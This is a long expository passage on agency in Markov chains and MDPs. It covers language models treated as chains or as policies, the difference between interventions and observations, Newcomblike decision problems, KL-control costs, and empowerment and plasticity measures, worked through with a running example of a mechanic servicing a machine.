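The weak point is the claim that a chain contains no agent, which can mean two things. It may mean that the definition of a Markov chain has no term for an agent. That is true, but the definition has no term for a motor either, and the machine still has one. Or it may mean that nothing a chain describes is ever an agent. The argument depends on this stronger claim, but summing over the actions doesn't establish it, because the sum removes the action from the notation while the mechanic is still in the workshop.

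The stronger claim also has an odd consequence. A finite MDP with discounting always has a fixed policy that is optimal from every state. A mechanic who worked out that policy and kept to it would stop being an agent, while a colleague who was still making mistakes might remain one.

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) looks for agents inside Markov chains. The thesis starts from the puzzle that a region with a human in it is usually more dangerous than one without, although the same laws of physics hold in both. Biehl defines an agent as an entity that exists within a larger system and perceives, acts and pursues goals. The larger system is a Markov chain with many variables. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that all follow the same rule. A "glider" is a small pattern that travels across this grid. After a few steps it may occupy none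 of its original cells, so a fixed set of variables can't represent it.

Biehl's proposed test for an entity is that every part of it makes the other parts more probable. For each way of cutting a pattern into parts, compute

log [ P(whole pattern) / product of P(each part) ]

The pattern is an entity if the smallest of these numbers is positive. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and leaves them on a table. The pattern "the first coin shows heads at noon and at one o'clock" has probability 1/2, while the probabilities of its two parts multiply to 1/4, so it is an entity. The pattern "both coins show heads at noon" has probability 1/4, the same as the product of its parts' probabilities, so it is not an entity. A coin lying on a table is therefore an entity by this standard, and Biehl remarks that a soap bubble is too.

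Passing the test is therefore far from sufficient for being an agent. Biehl also defines action and perception for such entities, but does not define goal-directedness and leaves undecided whether these chains can contain agents, so the stronger claim needs a separate argument. A chain on W and B is certainly too coarse to include a mechanic, but it is not obvious that a chain with variables for everything in the workshop is too.

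One could repair the argument by requiring that an agent be able to change its policy when circumstances change. But the argument would then depend on whether the system can adapt, and the fact that it forms a chain would be irrelevant.

### Text generation as a chain and as a policy

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. To generate text, a program samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. This is a hard case because the process can be described exactly as either a Markov chain or a policy.

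*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats each text that fits into a language model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can use as input, as a state. Each step adds a token, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, each with two possible successors. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the transition matrix has about 10^9632 non-zero entries.

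Zekri and colleagues prove that such a chain has a single long-run distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt, just as the machine's chance of being broken eventually stops depending on whether it started out broken. How long the chain takes to reach this distribution depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Their small test model, trained on a string of 0s and 1s, took about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2, but at 0.2 it had not reached the distribution after a million steps.

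People who train language models by reinforcement learning describe the same process as an MDP. In *Hista and Numca* (2026), the state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token with probability 1, and the only reward comes at the end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) remarks that this MDP needs no separately built policy, because the model's next-token probabilities already are one. Combining that policy with the transitions gives Zekri and colleagues' chain again, at least until the window is full. The MDP is an instance of the operator's switch, with all the randomness in the policy.

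If the text grows from "the cat" to "the cat sat", the action was "sat". The states reveal every action, unlike in the workshop, where a remote control could be hidden. But knowing the actions doesn't help us decide whether the model is an agent, because we could equally well describe the neglected machine as taking the action "go to B" whenever it breaks.

The number of actions also depends on how we describe the system. *SeeUPO* (2026) points out that if we treat a whole answer as one action, a single exchange with the model becomes a contextual bandit, a problem with one choice followed by a reward. A 300-token answer can count as 300 decisions or as one, and its probability is the same either way.

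Even the randomness depends on what we include in the state. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe a toy customer-support model that looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with probability 0.202, asks for clarification with probability 0.142 and denies the request with probability 0.019. A pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 selects the action. A deterministic algorithm generates that number, so if we fix the algorithm's internal state and everything else in the computation, the output is fixed too. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a model with a bounded context and a deterministic next token is equivalent to a finite-state machine, which moves among finitely many states by a fixed rule.

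In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues from a similar description that language models are not moral agents. Keshet says that probabilistic mappings from input to output, learned from data, fully describe how these models operate, and that random variation in their output isn't choice. The point about variation seems right, and it also applies to the coin-tossing mechanic. But every policy is a probabilistic mapping from input to output, including one that a careful person follows, so this description can't rule out language models as moral agents without also ruling out people. Keshet's case has to rest on the further requirements that a responsible agent has intentions of its own, acts for reasons and owns its commitments, none of which the MDP represents.

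### When tools and users answer back

So far, the environment has only appended tokens. When the model's output goes to a tool, such as a database, or to a user who replies, *SeeUPO* notes that the transitions between texts are no longer deterministic, because the next state includes feedback that the model did not generate.

Hydari and Iqbal illustrate the resulting loop with a refund dispute. The model generates text, and the surrounding program turns it into an action, such as looking up an order. The tool returns a result that depends on both the action and the current contents of the database, so the same lookup may return something different later. The program adds the result to the context, and the loop starts again.

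This also gives a reason to treat a whole tool call, rather than each token, as one action. In *CAPO* (2026), the environment responds once after each complete action, however many tokens the action contains, and the probability of a tool call is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats a whole tool call as one action. The probability of a trajectory then alternates between policy terms and transition terms that the policy can't set, as it did for the machine.

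These transition terms need not involve chance. The tools in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. A model generating text by itself can write that 17 × 23 is 400, and the next state will contain 400. If it sends 17 × 23 to a calculator instead, the next state will contain 391, whatever the model's policy is.

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) goes further and defines agency by this difference: a language model "becomes an agent through tool calling". Connecting a tool doesn't change the model's probabilities for any given context, so on this definition agency must be a property of the policy together with what it is connected to, not of the policy alone.

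*Position* (2025), a paper that warns against treating language-model agents as normal agents, objects that language models are stateless: they keep no record from one interaction to the next, whereas traditional agents change state over time. The model's parameters do stay fixed during use, but the loop as a whole changes state because the surrounding program stores the conversation and feeds it back into the model. In the joint chain, the memory m is in the context, outside the network.

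The whole process is still a Markov chain when it includes tools and users, provided they respond with fixed probabilities and the state includes the database and the user's state of mind. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026) uses one language model to simulate the environment in which another learns to call tools. Two language models then produce the transcript, one labelled "the agent" and the other "the environment". Swapping the labels wouldn't change the probability of any transcript, though it would change which model we train.

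Experiments are easier with tool-using models than in the workshop. *Inference after coding agents* describes how a researcher can reset a coding agent and run it again from the same request in a fresh copy of its files. The researcher could also change one tool call at that point and compare what follows. Hydari and Iqbal warn that fixing the random numbers doesn't keep a web page or a database the same between runs, and they suggest snapshots or recorded tool outputs. Snapshots are better for this experiment because a recording has no output for a call that the model never made.

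## What it means for an action to be chosen

Changing one of a coding agent's tool calls shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Similarly, the transition dynamics P(s'|s,a) describe what would happen if someone took action a in state s. The notation obscures this because a vertical bar in probability theory normally means "given that we have seen", and the outcomes we see after an action can differ from those we would get by taking it ourselves.

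### Seeing a service and doing one

Suppose half of the working machines in a large workshop are secretly worn. Their chances of breaking by the next step are:

| | Left alone | Serviced |
|---|---|---|
| **Worn** | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Fresh** | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The mechanic can hear which machines are worn, and services 90 per cent of those but only 10 per cent of the fresh ones. The log records services and breakdowns, but not wear. For 2,000 machines, the totals are:

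| | Worn | Fresh | Breakdowns | Share that break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Serviced** | 900 | 100 | 270 + 5 = 275 | 0.275 |
| **Left alone** | 100 | 900 | 50 + 90 = 140 | 0.14 |

A service lowers the risk of a breakdown for both kinds of machine. The serviced machines still break more often, because most of them were worn to begin with, so anyone who had only the log would think that a service roughly doubles the risk.

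To find the effect of doing a service, we have to keep the mix of machines the same. If somebody serviced all of them, a share of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175 would break. If nobody serviced any, the share would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. Setting a variable from outside in this way is an intervention, usually written do(a). With u for the hidden condition of the machine, the two calculations are

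P(s'|a) = Σ_u P(u|a) P(s'|u,a)

P(s'|do(a)) = Σ_u P(u) P(s'|u,a)

The two formulas differ only in their weights. The first uses the share of worn machines among those that got the action, and the second uses the share among all machines. The second is correct here because wear is the only thing that influences both whether a machine is serviced and whether it breaks down.

If the state includes wear, a worn machine breaks with probability 0.3 after a service, whether it was selected by the mechanic or by a coin flip. Likewise, in any MDP whose policy uses only the recorded history, the frequency with which s' follows state s and action a converges to P(s'|s,a).

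If wear stays hidden, correcting the two numbers does not turn W and B into an MDP, because the chance of breaking still depends on the machine's past. An unserviced machine that survives its first step is worn with probability 0.36 instead of 0.5, so its chance of breaking at the next step falls from 0.30 to 0.24.

### Models that take their own actions as evidence

Reinforcement learning usually avoids the confusion between seeing and doing because it keeps the agent outside the probabilistic model, as Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shaking the foundations*. An action is then a label that selects one probability distribution from a family, rather than a random variable that could carry information about hidden causes.

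A sequence model, which predicts each item in a sequence from the earlier ones, may treat actions and observations alike. Ortega and colleagues show how this can go wrong using an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on the expert's record learns to predict a prize after a box is opened. This prediction is correct for the expert. But if the model has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is, it opens each with probability 1/2 and predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although its true chance is 1/2.

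The error arises because the prize's location caused the expert's choice but not the model's. If the model treats its own action as an intervention, the probability of each location stays at 1/2. Predicting correctly requires knowledge of what causes what, because the confident prediction would be correct if opening a box put the prize there.

In a second example, a gambling machine has five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Ortega and colleagues had a model imitate this expert for twenty rounds without knowing which arm was best. In three sample runs, the model took its own pulls as evidence of which arm was best, and in two of them it mostly pulled a wrong arm. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, so each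 pull multiplied the model's odds for that arm over any other by 6. If the arm then failed to pay, the odds were divided by only 3, so even a losing pull doubled them. In three other runs, the model treated its pulls as interventions and learned only from the payouts, and it ended up mostly pulling the best arm.

The same can happen in conversation. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after the customer has twice corrected it to tacos, because it treats its earlier announcements as evidence about the menu. They propose treating the customer's words as observations and the chatbot's own words as interventions. One way to train a model to do this is to let it act and have an expert show what they would have done at that point. Recorded demonstrations alone are not enough in general, however many there are, because they don't reveal what the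 demonstrators knew.

This warning was about models that learn only by prediction. Developers have since widely used reinforcement learning on text the model itself generates. In this training, a model that builds on its own mistake loses reward if the final answer is wrong. This discourages self-delusion, but only where the resulting error lowers the reward. Ortega and colleagues also expected the problem to be small wherever observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

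### Whether choosers can predict their own choices

The model with the two boxes has a probability for its own next action, 1/2 for each box. Some philosophers think that a person who is still deciding should have no such probabilities. A waiter may think it 70 per cent likely that a guest will order red wine, but on this view the guest can't rationally give that choice any probability while deliberating. Wolfgang Spohn argued for this in 1977, and Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* defends a related position. Gaifman's *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999) derives similar limits on self-prediction from a ban on circularity, like the bans that Russell and others used against logical paradoxes.

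Spohn's main argument is that "probabilities for acts play no role in decision making", a view Hájek quotes and rejects in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. On this view, a decision depends on how good each act's results would be, not on how likely the act is. The Bellman optimality equation fits this view, since the value it gives to servicing a broken machine does not depend on how likely the mechanic is to service it now. But the mechanic does need to predict some later choices, because preventive service was worthwhile only when later breakdowns would go unrepaired. Spohn and Levi can accept this, since their claim concerns only the choice under deliberation.

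Hájek replies that some decision theories use probabilities for present acts. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, the value of an act depends on P(state and act)/P(act). More importantly, a probability that is useless for making a decision may still be useful for something else. Suppose someone is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he is not allowed to assign a probability to going to Iraq, he is not allowed to assign one to her worrying either, although her worrying isn't something he is deciding.

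Spohn also argues that if probabilities are measured by the odds at which people would bet, people don't seem to have probabilities for their own acts. Suppose the machine works, so that servicing it is worse than leaving it alone by about 0.12, and somebody offers the mechanic an even-odds bet that the mechanic will service it. With a stake of 0.1, the mechanic should refuse, because winning would not make up for the unnecessary service. With a stake of 1, the mechanic should accept, service the machine and win the bet. The odds are the same in both cases, so the mechanic's answer depends on the size of the gain and doesn't measure a probability.

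Hájek takes this as a reason not to identify probabilities with betting odds. Someone who is nearly certain to fall asleep tonight may become much less certain after being promised a million dollars for doing so. The bet changes the chance of the event, but the event already had a probability before anyone offered the bet.

Levi's own argument, as Hájek reconstructs it, begins with a rational chooser who assigns probabilities to the options and is certain to choose rationally, and so is certain not to take any irrational option. If an option counts as available only when the chooser might take it, then no irrational option is available, and the principles of choice have nothing to exclude.

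Each step is open to doubt. People may not be certain that they are rational, or they may be certain that they will choose the best option without having worked out which one it is. And people can often do things that they are certain they won't do. Actions in an MDP are available in this last sense, because an action stays in the table even if the policy gives it probability 0.

Hájek also draws on a reply by James Joyce, who holds that a deliberator's own intention is better evidence about what will happen than any past behaviour an onlooker could use, so choosers are unusually well placed to predict their choices. Wlodek Rabinowicz, another critic, took Spohn and Levi to hold that betting rates for one's own options lead to contradiction. Levi answers that neither of them claims this without further assumptions. Both claim that probabilities for one's own options are not useful in deliberation.

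In that modest form, the claim is right about choosing the best action in an MDP, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are absent or irrational. For example, a mechanic who will decide on a service by tossing a fair coin knows that the chance of a service is 1/2.

### Options in a deterministic world

A mechanic who compares two actions treats both as possible. But if the laws of physics are deterministic, those laws and the state of the world a million years ago already determine what the mechanic will do. List (2011) argues in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* that both actions can still be possible for the mechanic.

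His argument depends on describing the same world in more and less detail. Physical determinism means that two possible histories that agree up to some moment also agree from then on. A psychological description, such as "the mechanic knows that the machine is broken, has the tools and is still undecided", leaves out almost all the physical detail, so many physical states fit it. Under the physical laws, some of these states may lead to the mechanic servicing the machine and others may not. The psychological state is therefore compatible with either action, even though no physical history branches.

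*Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?* (Gebharter, 2020) gives a numerical example with three physical histories, which have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The last two look the same at the psychological level for two steps and then separate. Someone in the psychological state they share follows the second history with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and the third with probability 0.625.

Gebharter then uses the example against List. He argues that in a deterministic world, the person is in exactly one physical state, whether or not anyone knows which. Giving that state probability 1 leaves only one course of action at either level. The figures 0.375 and 0.625 would therefore explain why people feel free, but would not show that they are free.

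List holds that the best theory of human action should settle what a person can do, and that this theory is currently some form of decision theory, not physics. So he leaves the exact physical state out of the calculation. Decision theory attributes several options to people, and adding an option can change its predictions even if nobody takes that option, so List counts the options as real for the same reason that a physicist counts electrons as real. He also argues from ordinary language that "Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar" normally means he could have done so given his capacities, not given the entire physical history of the world. List accepts that his account would be false if human psychology were deterministic.

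According to *No Easy Compatibilism*, this approach has a hidden difficulty. The actual past and laws allow only one future, including only one psychological future, so List has to let either the past or the laws vary when he asks what somebody can do, and he needs a reason for doing so. The paper compares this to a video game in which the player sees two possible next scenes, although the state of the code already determines which will appear. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* raises a similar objection with an "atomic slit case", in which physical information is relevant to what an agent can do.

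The two sides hold different facts fixed when they ask what is possible, and the branching diagrams don't determine which facts those should be. The neglected machine also shows that branching is not enough for choice. "Works" covers many physical states, and in a deterministic world some of them lead to a breakdown at the next step and others don't. At the level of W and B, the machine can therefore either keep working or break down, but it isn't choosing. List's later paper, *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), also requires that the system act on beliefs and desires, and that these make the difference to what it does. The mechanic and the machine both have branching futures, but only the mechanic meets these two conditions.

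An MDP does not require settling any of this. The entry P(W|B, service) = 0.8 describes what would happen if somebody serviced a broken machine. It can be true even if the laws of physics guarantee that nobody will, just as it can be true that a glass would break if dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. Either a deterministic timer or a free person can supply the action, and the chooser may or may not assign probabilities to its own actions. The MDP does require that we can replace one policy with another without changing the transition dynamics.

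### When the environment responds to the policy

Suppose the mechanic's contract promises to repair every breakdown, and somebody pins it to the workshop wall. The operators read it and run the machine harder, which raises its chance of breaking from 0.2 to 0.5 per step and lowers the average reward of "service only when broken" from 0.74 to 0.50. If the workshop had tried out the policy in secret, it would have measured a breakage rate of 0.2 and expected an average reward of 0.74.

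The operators are reacting to the policy itself, before the mechanic has done anything. If they reacted only to repairs they had seen, we could add those repairs to the state and have an MDP again. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies the general case, in which the environment depends on the policy. One of its examples is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers can't tell which day it is, so the experiment may favour careful driving. Once many such cars are on the road and everyone knows that they are careful, people cut in front of them. The cars' journeys then take longer, and some of the safety benefit is lost.

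Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process as an MDP whose transition probabilities and rewards may depend on the policy as well as on the state and action. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A transparent box contains some money, and an opaque box contains either a larger sum or nothing. A player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the player chooses, a predictor puts the larger sum in the opaque box only if it expects the player to take that box alone.

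In their version, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the player's policy takes only the opaque box with probability p, the predictor fills it with probability p. The expected rewards are

one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

whole policy: p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

Under any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But the policy's value rises with p, the probability of taking one box, so the best policy always takes one box and earns 10, while always taking both earns 5.

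This could not happen in an ordinary MDP, where shifting probability towards a better action in some state improves the policy if the policy is the same afterwards. In this problem, the shift also empties the opaque box. The optimal policy therefore has a value of 10, while the maximum over actions under that policy is 15, which violates the Bellman optimality equation.

Adjusting a policy by differentiating trajectory probabilities has the same problem. This method ignores how the transitions and rewards change with the policy, so the estimated slope of the value with respect to p is 10p − (10p + 5) = −5. The true slope is +5, so each update moves the policy in the wrong direction.

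Bell and colleagues prove their results for value-based learners such as Q-learning, which increasingly take the action with the highest estimated value. If such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is at least as good as every alternative, given that the learner follows that policy. Otherwise the learner would discover the better action and switch. In Newcomb's problem the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the learner cannot settle on the best policy, which is to take one. The proof assumes that the learner explores enough to estimate the alternatives accurately. A learner that stops exploring could keep taking one box and do better as a result.

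If the dynamics and rewards depend continuously on the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, but a learner may never reach it. In "Death in Damascus", a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to each city with the probability that the traveller's policy assigns to it. Avoiding Death is worth 10. If the traveller stays with probability p, the expected reward is 20p(1 − p), which is 0 for either fixed choice and has a maximum of 5 at p = 1/2. Every finite discounted MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, but here the only optimal policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2.

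That policy is also the only ratifiable one. A learner that takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it occasionally explores, never tosses a fair coin, so it cannot settle on any policy. A learner that gives similar probabilities to actions with similar estimates can settle on one. In simulations of a lopsided version, where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, Bell and colleagues found that such a learner reliably reached that policy if its randomness decreased slowly enough. They also constructed a three-action problem in which even this kind of learner almost surely never settles.

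Here a chooser's probabilities for its own acts are useful, contrary to Spohn's general claim. Hájek describes a theory by Brian Skyrms in which deliberators repeatedly raise the probability of whichever options look better than their current mixture. A traveller who leans towards Damascus has reason to expect Death there, which makes Aleppo look better, and one who leans towards Aleppo has the same reason to prefer Damascus. The traveller has a reason to change unless the probability of choosing each city is 1/2.

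Treating the whole policy as the choice is one way to restore the separation between choice and environment. In Newcomb's problem, the player then picks p once, and the environment returns 5 + 5p. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that assign values to policies and find the best of those they consider, which may be impractical when there are many policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements another approach for problems with a single state. Its agent plans for the worst case, meaning the lowest expected reward across a range of possible environments.

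In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the action itself with a fixed accuracy, say 99 per cent. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary MDP can represent this, provided the player can't randomise unpredictably. But the modeller must decide which probabilities to put in the table. If the entries are frequencies among players, the opaque box is full for 99 per cent of those who take it alone and 1 per cent of those who take both, so taking one box is better. If the entries instead give the effects of each action, the box must have the same chance of being full in both rows, because the predictor has already filled it or left it empty. Taking both boxes is then better by the contents of the transparent box.

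## Measuring how much the choices matter

Servicing the machine raises its chance of working at the next step from 0.1 to 0.8 if it is broken, but only from 0.8 to 0.95 if it already works. In an ordinary MDP these effects are the same under every policy, so we can measure their size. The simplest measure is the difference in probability, which is 0.7 for a broken machine and 0.15 for a working one. With many states and actions, or with effects that build up over several steps, there is no single difference to calculate. Researchers have used measures from information theory that cover these cases too.

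### The cost of changing a chain

One approach compares what a controller makes happen with what would have happened anyway. The passive dynamics of a system are its transition probabilities when nobody exerts control. For the machine, these are the two "leave alone" rows. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), lets a controller adjust the passive probabilities directly instead of choosing from a list of actions. The controller picks a number u_j for every possible next state j, and the chain then moves from state i to state j with probability

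p_ij(u) = p_ij exp(u_j)

A positive u_j makes state j more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, but the adjusted probabilities must still sum to 1. No value of u_j can produce a transition that has probability 0 under the passive dynamics, so this controller could not repair a machine that never recovers by itself.

Todorov charges the controller for the change. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For controlled probabilities c_j and passive probabilities p_j, it is

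KL(c‖p) = Σ_j c_j log(c_j / p_j)

The KL divergence is 0 if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Moving a broken machine's chance of recovery from 0.1 to 0.8 costs

0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.66 − 0.30 = 1.36 nats

Todorov describes this as a set of payments. The controller pays ln 8 ≈ 2.08 if the machine recovers and receives 1.50 if it doesn't, so the average payment is 1.36 nats. The same calculation for a working machine gives only 0.09 nats. The KL cost measures how surprising the results would be if nobody had intervened. It doesn't measure labour or spare parts, since the workshop pays 0.3 for a service in either state. Someone who knows both recovery rates and watches a serviced machine gains, on average, 1.36 nats of evidence that the mechanic was present from each step that starts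 with the machine broken.

Todorov chose this cost because it makes the best control easy to find. Let q(i) be the cost of spending a step in state i, and v(i) the lowest expected total cost from state i until the process reaches a final state. The Bellman equation is

v(i) = min over u of [ q(i) + Σ_j p_ij(u) ( log(p_ij(u)/p_ij) + v(j) ) ]

Now define the desirability of a state as z(j) = exp(−v(j)), so that v(j) = −log z(j). The two logarithms combine into log[ p_ij(u) / (p_ij z(j)) ]. The products p_ij z(j) don't sum to 1, but dividing them by their total, N(i) = Σ_k p_ik z(k), turns them into a probability distribution. The equation becomes

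v(i) = min over u of [ q(i) − log N(i) + KL( p_ij(u) ‖ p_ij z(j)/N(i) ) ]

Only the KL term depends on u. Its smallest value is 0, which it reaches when the two distributions are equal, so the best transition probabilities are

p*_ij = p_ij z(j) / Σ_k p_ik z(k)

The controller therefore takes the passive probabilities and tilts them towards desirable states. What remains is v(i) = q(i) − log N(i), or z(i) = exp(−q(i)) Σ_j p_ij z(j). If G is the diagonal matrix with entries exp(−q(i)) and P is the passive transition matrix, this is

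z = GPz

This equation is linear and, unlike the Bellman optimality equation, contains no maximum or minimum. We can solve it by starting with z = 1 everywhere and repeatedly multiplying by GP.

Suppose each step with the machine broken has a cost of 1, and the job ends as soon as the machine works. Then z(W) = 1 and z(B) = e^(−1) × (0.1 + 0.9 z(B)), which gives z(B) ≈ 0.055. The per-step chance of recovery that minimizes the expected total cost is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.055) ≈ 0.67. That minimum cost is −ln 0.055 ≈ 2.90, split about evenly between downtime and control. The expected total cost would be 10 if the machine were left to recover by itself, and 2.95 if the chance of recovery were raised to 0.8.

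Todorov (2014) points out in *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* that z(i) is also the average of exp(−total cost) over uncontrolled trajectories. A program can therefore estimate the best control by observing only the passive chain. Todorov's 2006 paper gives such a method, which matched Q-learning on a small grid world and beat it on a larger one. This works only because the model already specifies what a controller can do and what it costs, since observing a neglected machine would not reveal what servicing it actually does.

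Developers who fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning often use a penalty of the same form. They subtract from the reward a multiple β of the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the model being trained and those of a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The reference model takes the place of the passive dynamics, and the best next-token probabilities are again the reference probabilities reweighted towards desirable continuations. But the reference model is a baseline that the developers chose. It doesn't describe what happens to a text when nobody acts on it, because such a text doesn't grow.

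### Actions as messages

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) measures a system's control over the world by treating the path from its actions, through the world, to its own sensors as a communication channel. It defines empowerment as the capacity of this channel, the largest amount of information that the actions can carry into a later observation. Empowerment is zero if the system perceives the same result whichever of a hundred actions it takes, and higher if it can reliably bring about either of two results that it can tell apart.

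The mutual information I(A; S') is the average number of bits that the next state S' reveals about the action A. It depends on how often each action occurs, so the channel capacity is its maximum over all ways of choosing the action:

E(s) = max over p(a) of Σ_a p(a) Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) log₂[ P(s'|s,a) / P̄(s'|s) ]

Here P̄(s'|s) is the average of P(s'|s,a) over the actions. The inner sum is the KL divergence, in bits, between the distribution of next states after one action and this average. Empowerment compares the available actions with one another, so unlike Todorov's cost it doesn't require passive dynamics.

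If a mechanic services a broken machine half the time, it works at the next step with probability 0.45. Someone who doesn't know the mechanic's action has 0.993 bits of uncertainty about the next state. Someone who does know it has 0.469 bits if the mechanic left the machine alone and 0.722 if the mechanic serviced it, an average of 0.595. The difference is 0.397 bits, and servicing slightly less than half the time raises it to its maximum, about 0.40, which is the mechanic's empowerment in that state. For a working machine, empowerment is only about 0.04 bits. If the only alternative to leaving the machine alone were pressing an unconnected button, empowerment would be 0 in both states.

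Klyubin and colleagues also define empowerment over n steps, as the most information that a sequence of n actions can carry into the final observation. Over two steps, it is about 0.46 bits for a machine that starts out broken and 0.10 for one that starts out working. If the results are deterministic, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. In one of their examples, an agent on an infinite grid can stay put or move to any of the four neighbouring squares. It can reach 61 squares in five steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits. A fixed box in the way lowers this slightly, to 5.86 in the worst position. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also affect where the box ends up. But if the agent has no sensor for the pushable box, the figure is 5.93 everywhere, because empowerment counts only effects that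 the agent can sense.

Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as an all-purpose aim for artificial agents, which they summarise as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." They point out that people seek money and status, which let them do more, and that players of board games like Othello try to have many moves available. The condition "everything else being equal" matters in the case of the machine, where empowerment is ten times higher when the machine is broken, because then there is something to fix. A mechanic who cared only about empowerment would therefore prefer a broken machine.

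### When actions respond to observations

This definition fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. Suppose a button switches a lamp on if it is off and off if it is on, and the lamp is equally likely to start on or off. Someone who chooses whether to press the button without seeing the lamp has no influence on the chance that it ends up on, which is 1/2 either way. If they can see the lamp first, they can decide whether it ends up on. A measure that allows for feedback has to count this as one bit of control.

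Feedback also creates a problem, because actions and observations can now be related for the wrong reason. Under the policy "service only when broken", the services in the log match the breakdowns perfectly, but this is because the mechanic looks at the machine. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't distinguish this from services that affect the machine. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, instead use directed information, which an earlier version of empowerment with feedback had already adopted. For actions A₁, …, A_n, each followed by an observation O_i, it is

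I(A → O) = Σ_i I(A₁, …, A_i ; O_i | O₁, …, O_{i−1})

Each term measures only how much knowing the actions so far improves a prediction of the next observation, given all earlier observations. Empowerment with feedback is the maximum of this sum over policies.

When the mechanic services only broken machines, directed information from actions to states is zero. Anyone who knows the state also knows the action, so learning the action doesn't improve any prediction. The coin-flip policy yields about 0.12 bits per step. The most that any policy can yield in the long run is about 0.14 bits per step, and a policy that achieves this leaves a broken machine alone about two-thirds of the time. To send information, a sender has to vary the message in ways the receiver can't predict, which conflicts with always making the needed repair.

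Hidden causes can also make directed information misleading. If wear is not recorded, for instance, directed information would be positive even if services did nothing, because the mechanic mostly services worn machines. Abel and colleagues avoid this by assuming that actions depend only on the recorded history and chance.

### Influence in the other direction

Abel and colleagues use the term plasticity for how strongly observations influence actions. They define it as the directed information from observations to actions, I(O → A). For a set of environments, they take the maximum over the set. The workshop's timer has zero plasticity because its actions depend only on the number of steps, and the coin has zero plasticity too. A deterministic policy can have high plasticity if the observations are unpredictable.

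For the machine's five policies, the long-run figures in bits per step are:

| Policy | From actions to states | From states to actions | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never service | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Always service | 0 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Service only when broken | 0 | 0.722 | 0.74 |
| Service only when working | 0 | 0.347 | 0.467 |
| Flip a coin each step | 0.117 | 0 | 0.633 |

Abel and colleagues define an agent as a function from histories to probabilities of actions, and an environment as a function from histories to probabilities of observations. The two definitions differ only in their labels, and swapping the labels turns the agent's plasticity into the environment's empowerment and vice versa. Abel and colleagues therefore call plasticity the mirror of empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment, because her observations are his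 moves.

They also prove that plasticity and empowerment add up to the total information that the actions and observations carry about each other. This total can't exceed the information that either sequence could contain. Over T steps, with |A| possible actions and |O| possible observations, the sum is therefore at most T times the logarithm of |A| or |O|, whichever is smaller. (The printed theorem gives the length of a window from step a to step b as b − a, which is one step too few.) For the machine, the limit is one bit per step.

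Abel and colleagues illustrate the resulting tension with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can get a new bit of information at every step. In the room at the other end, the lever fully controls the light, so the mouse can't learn anything new from it. The rooms in between allow some control and some new information.

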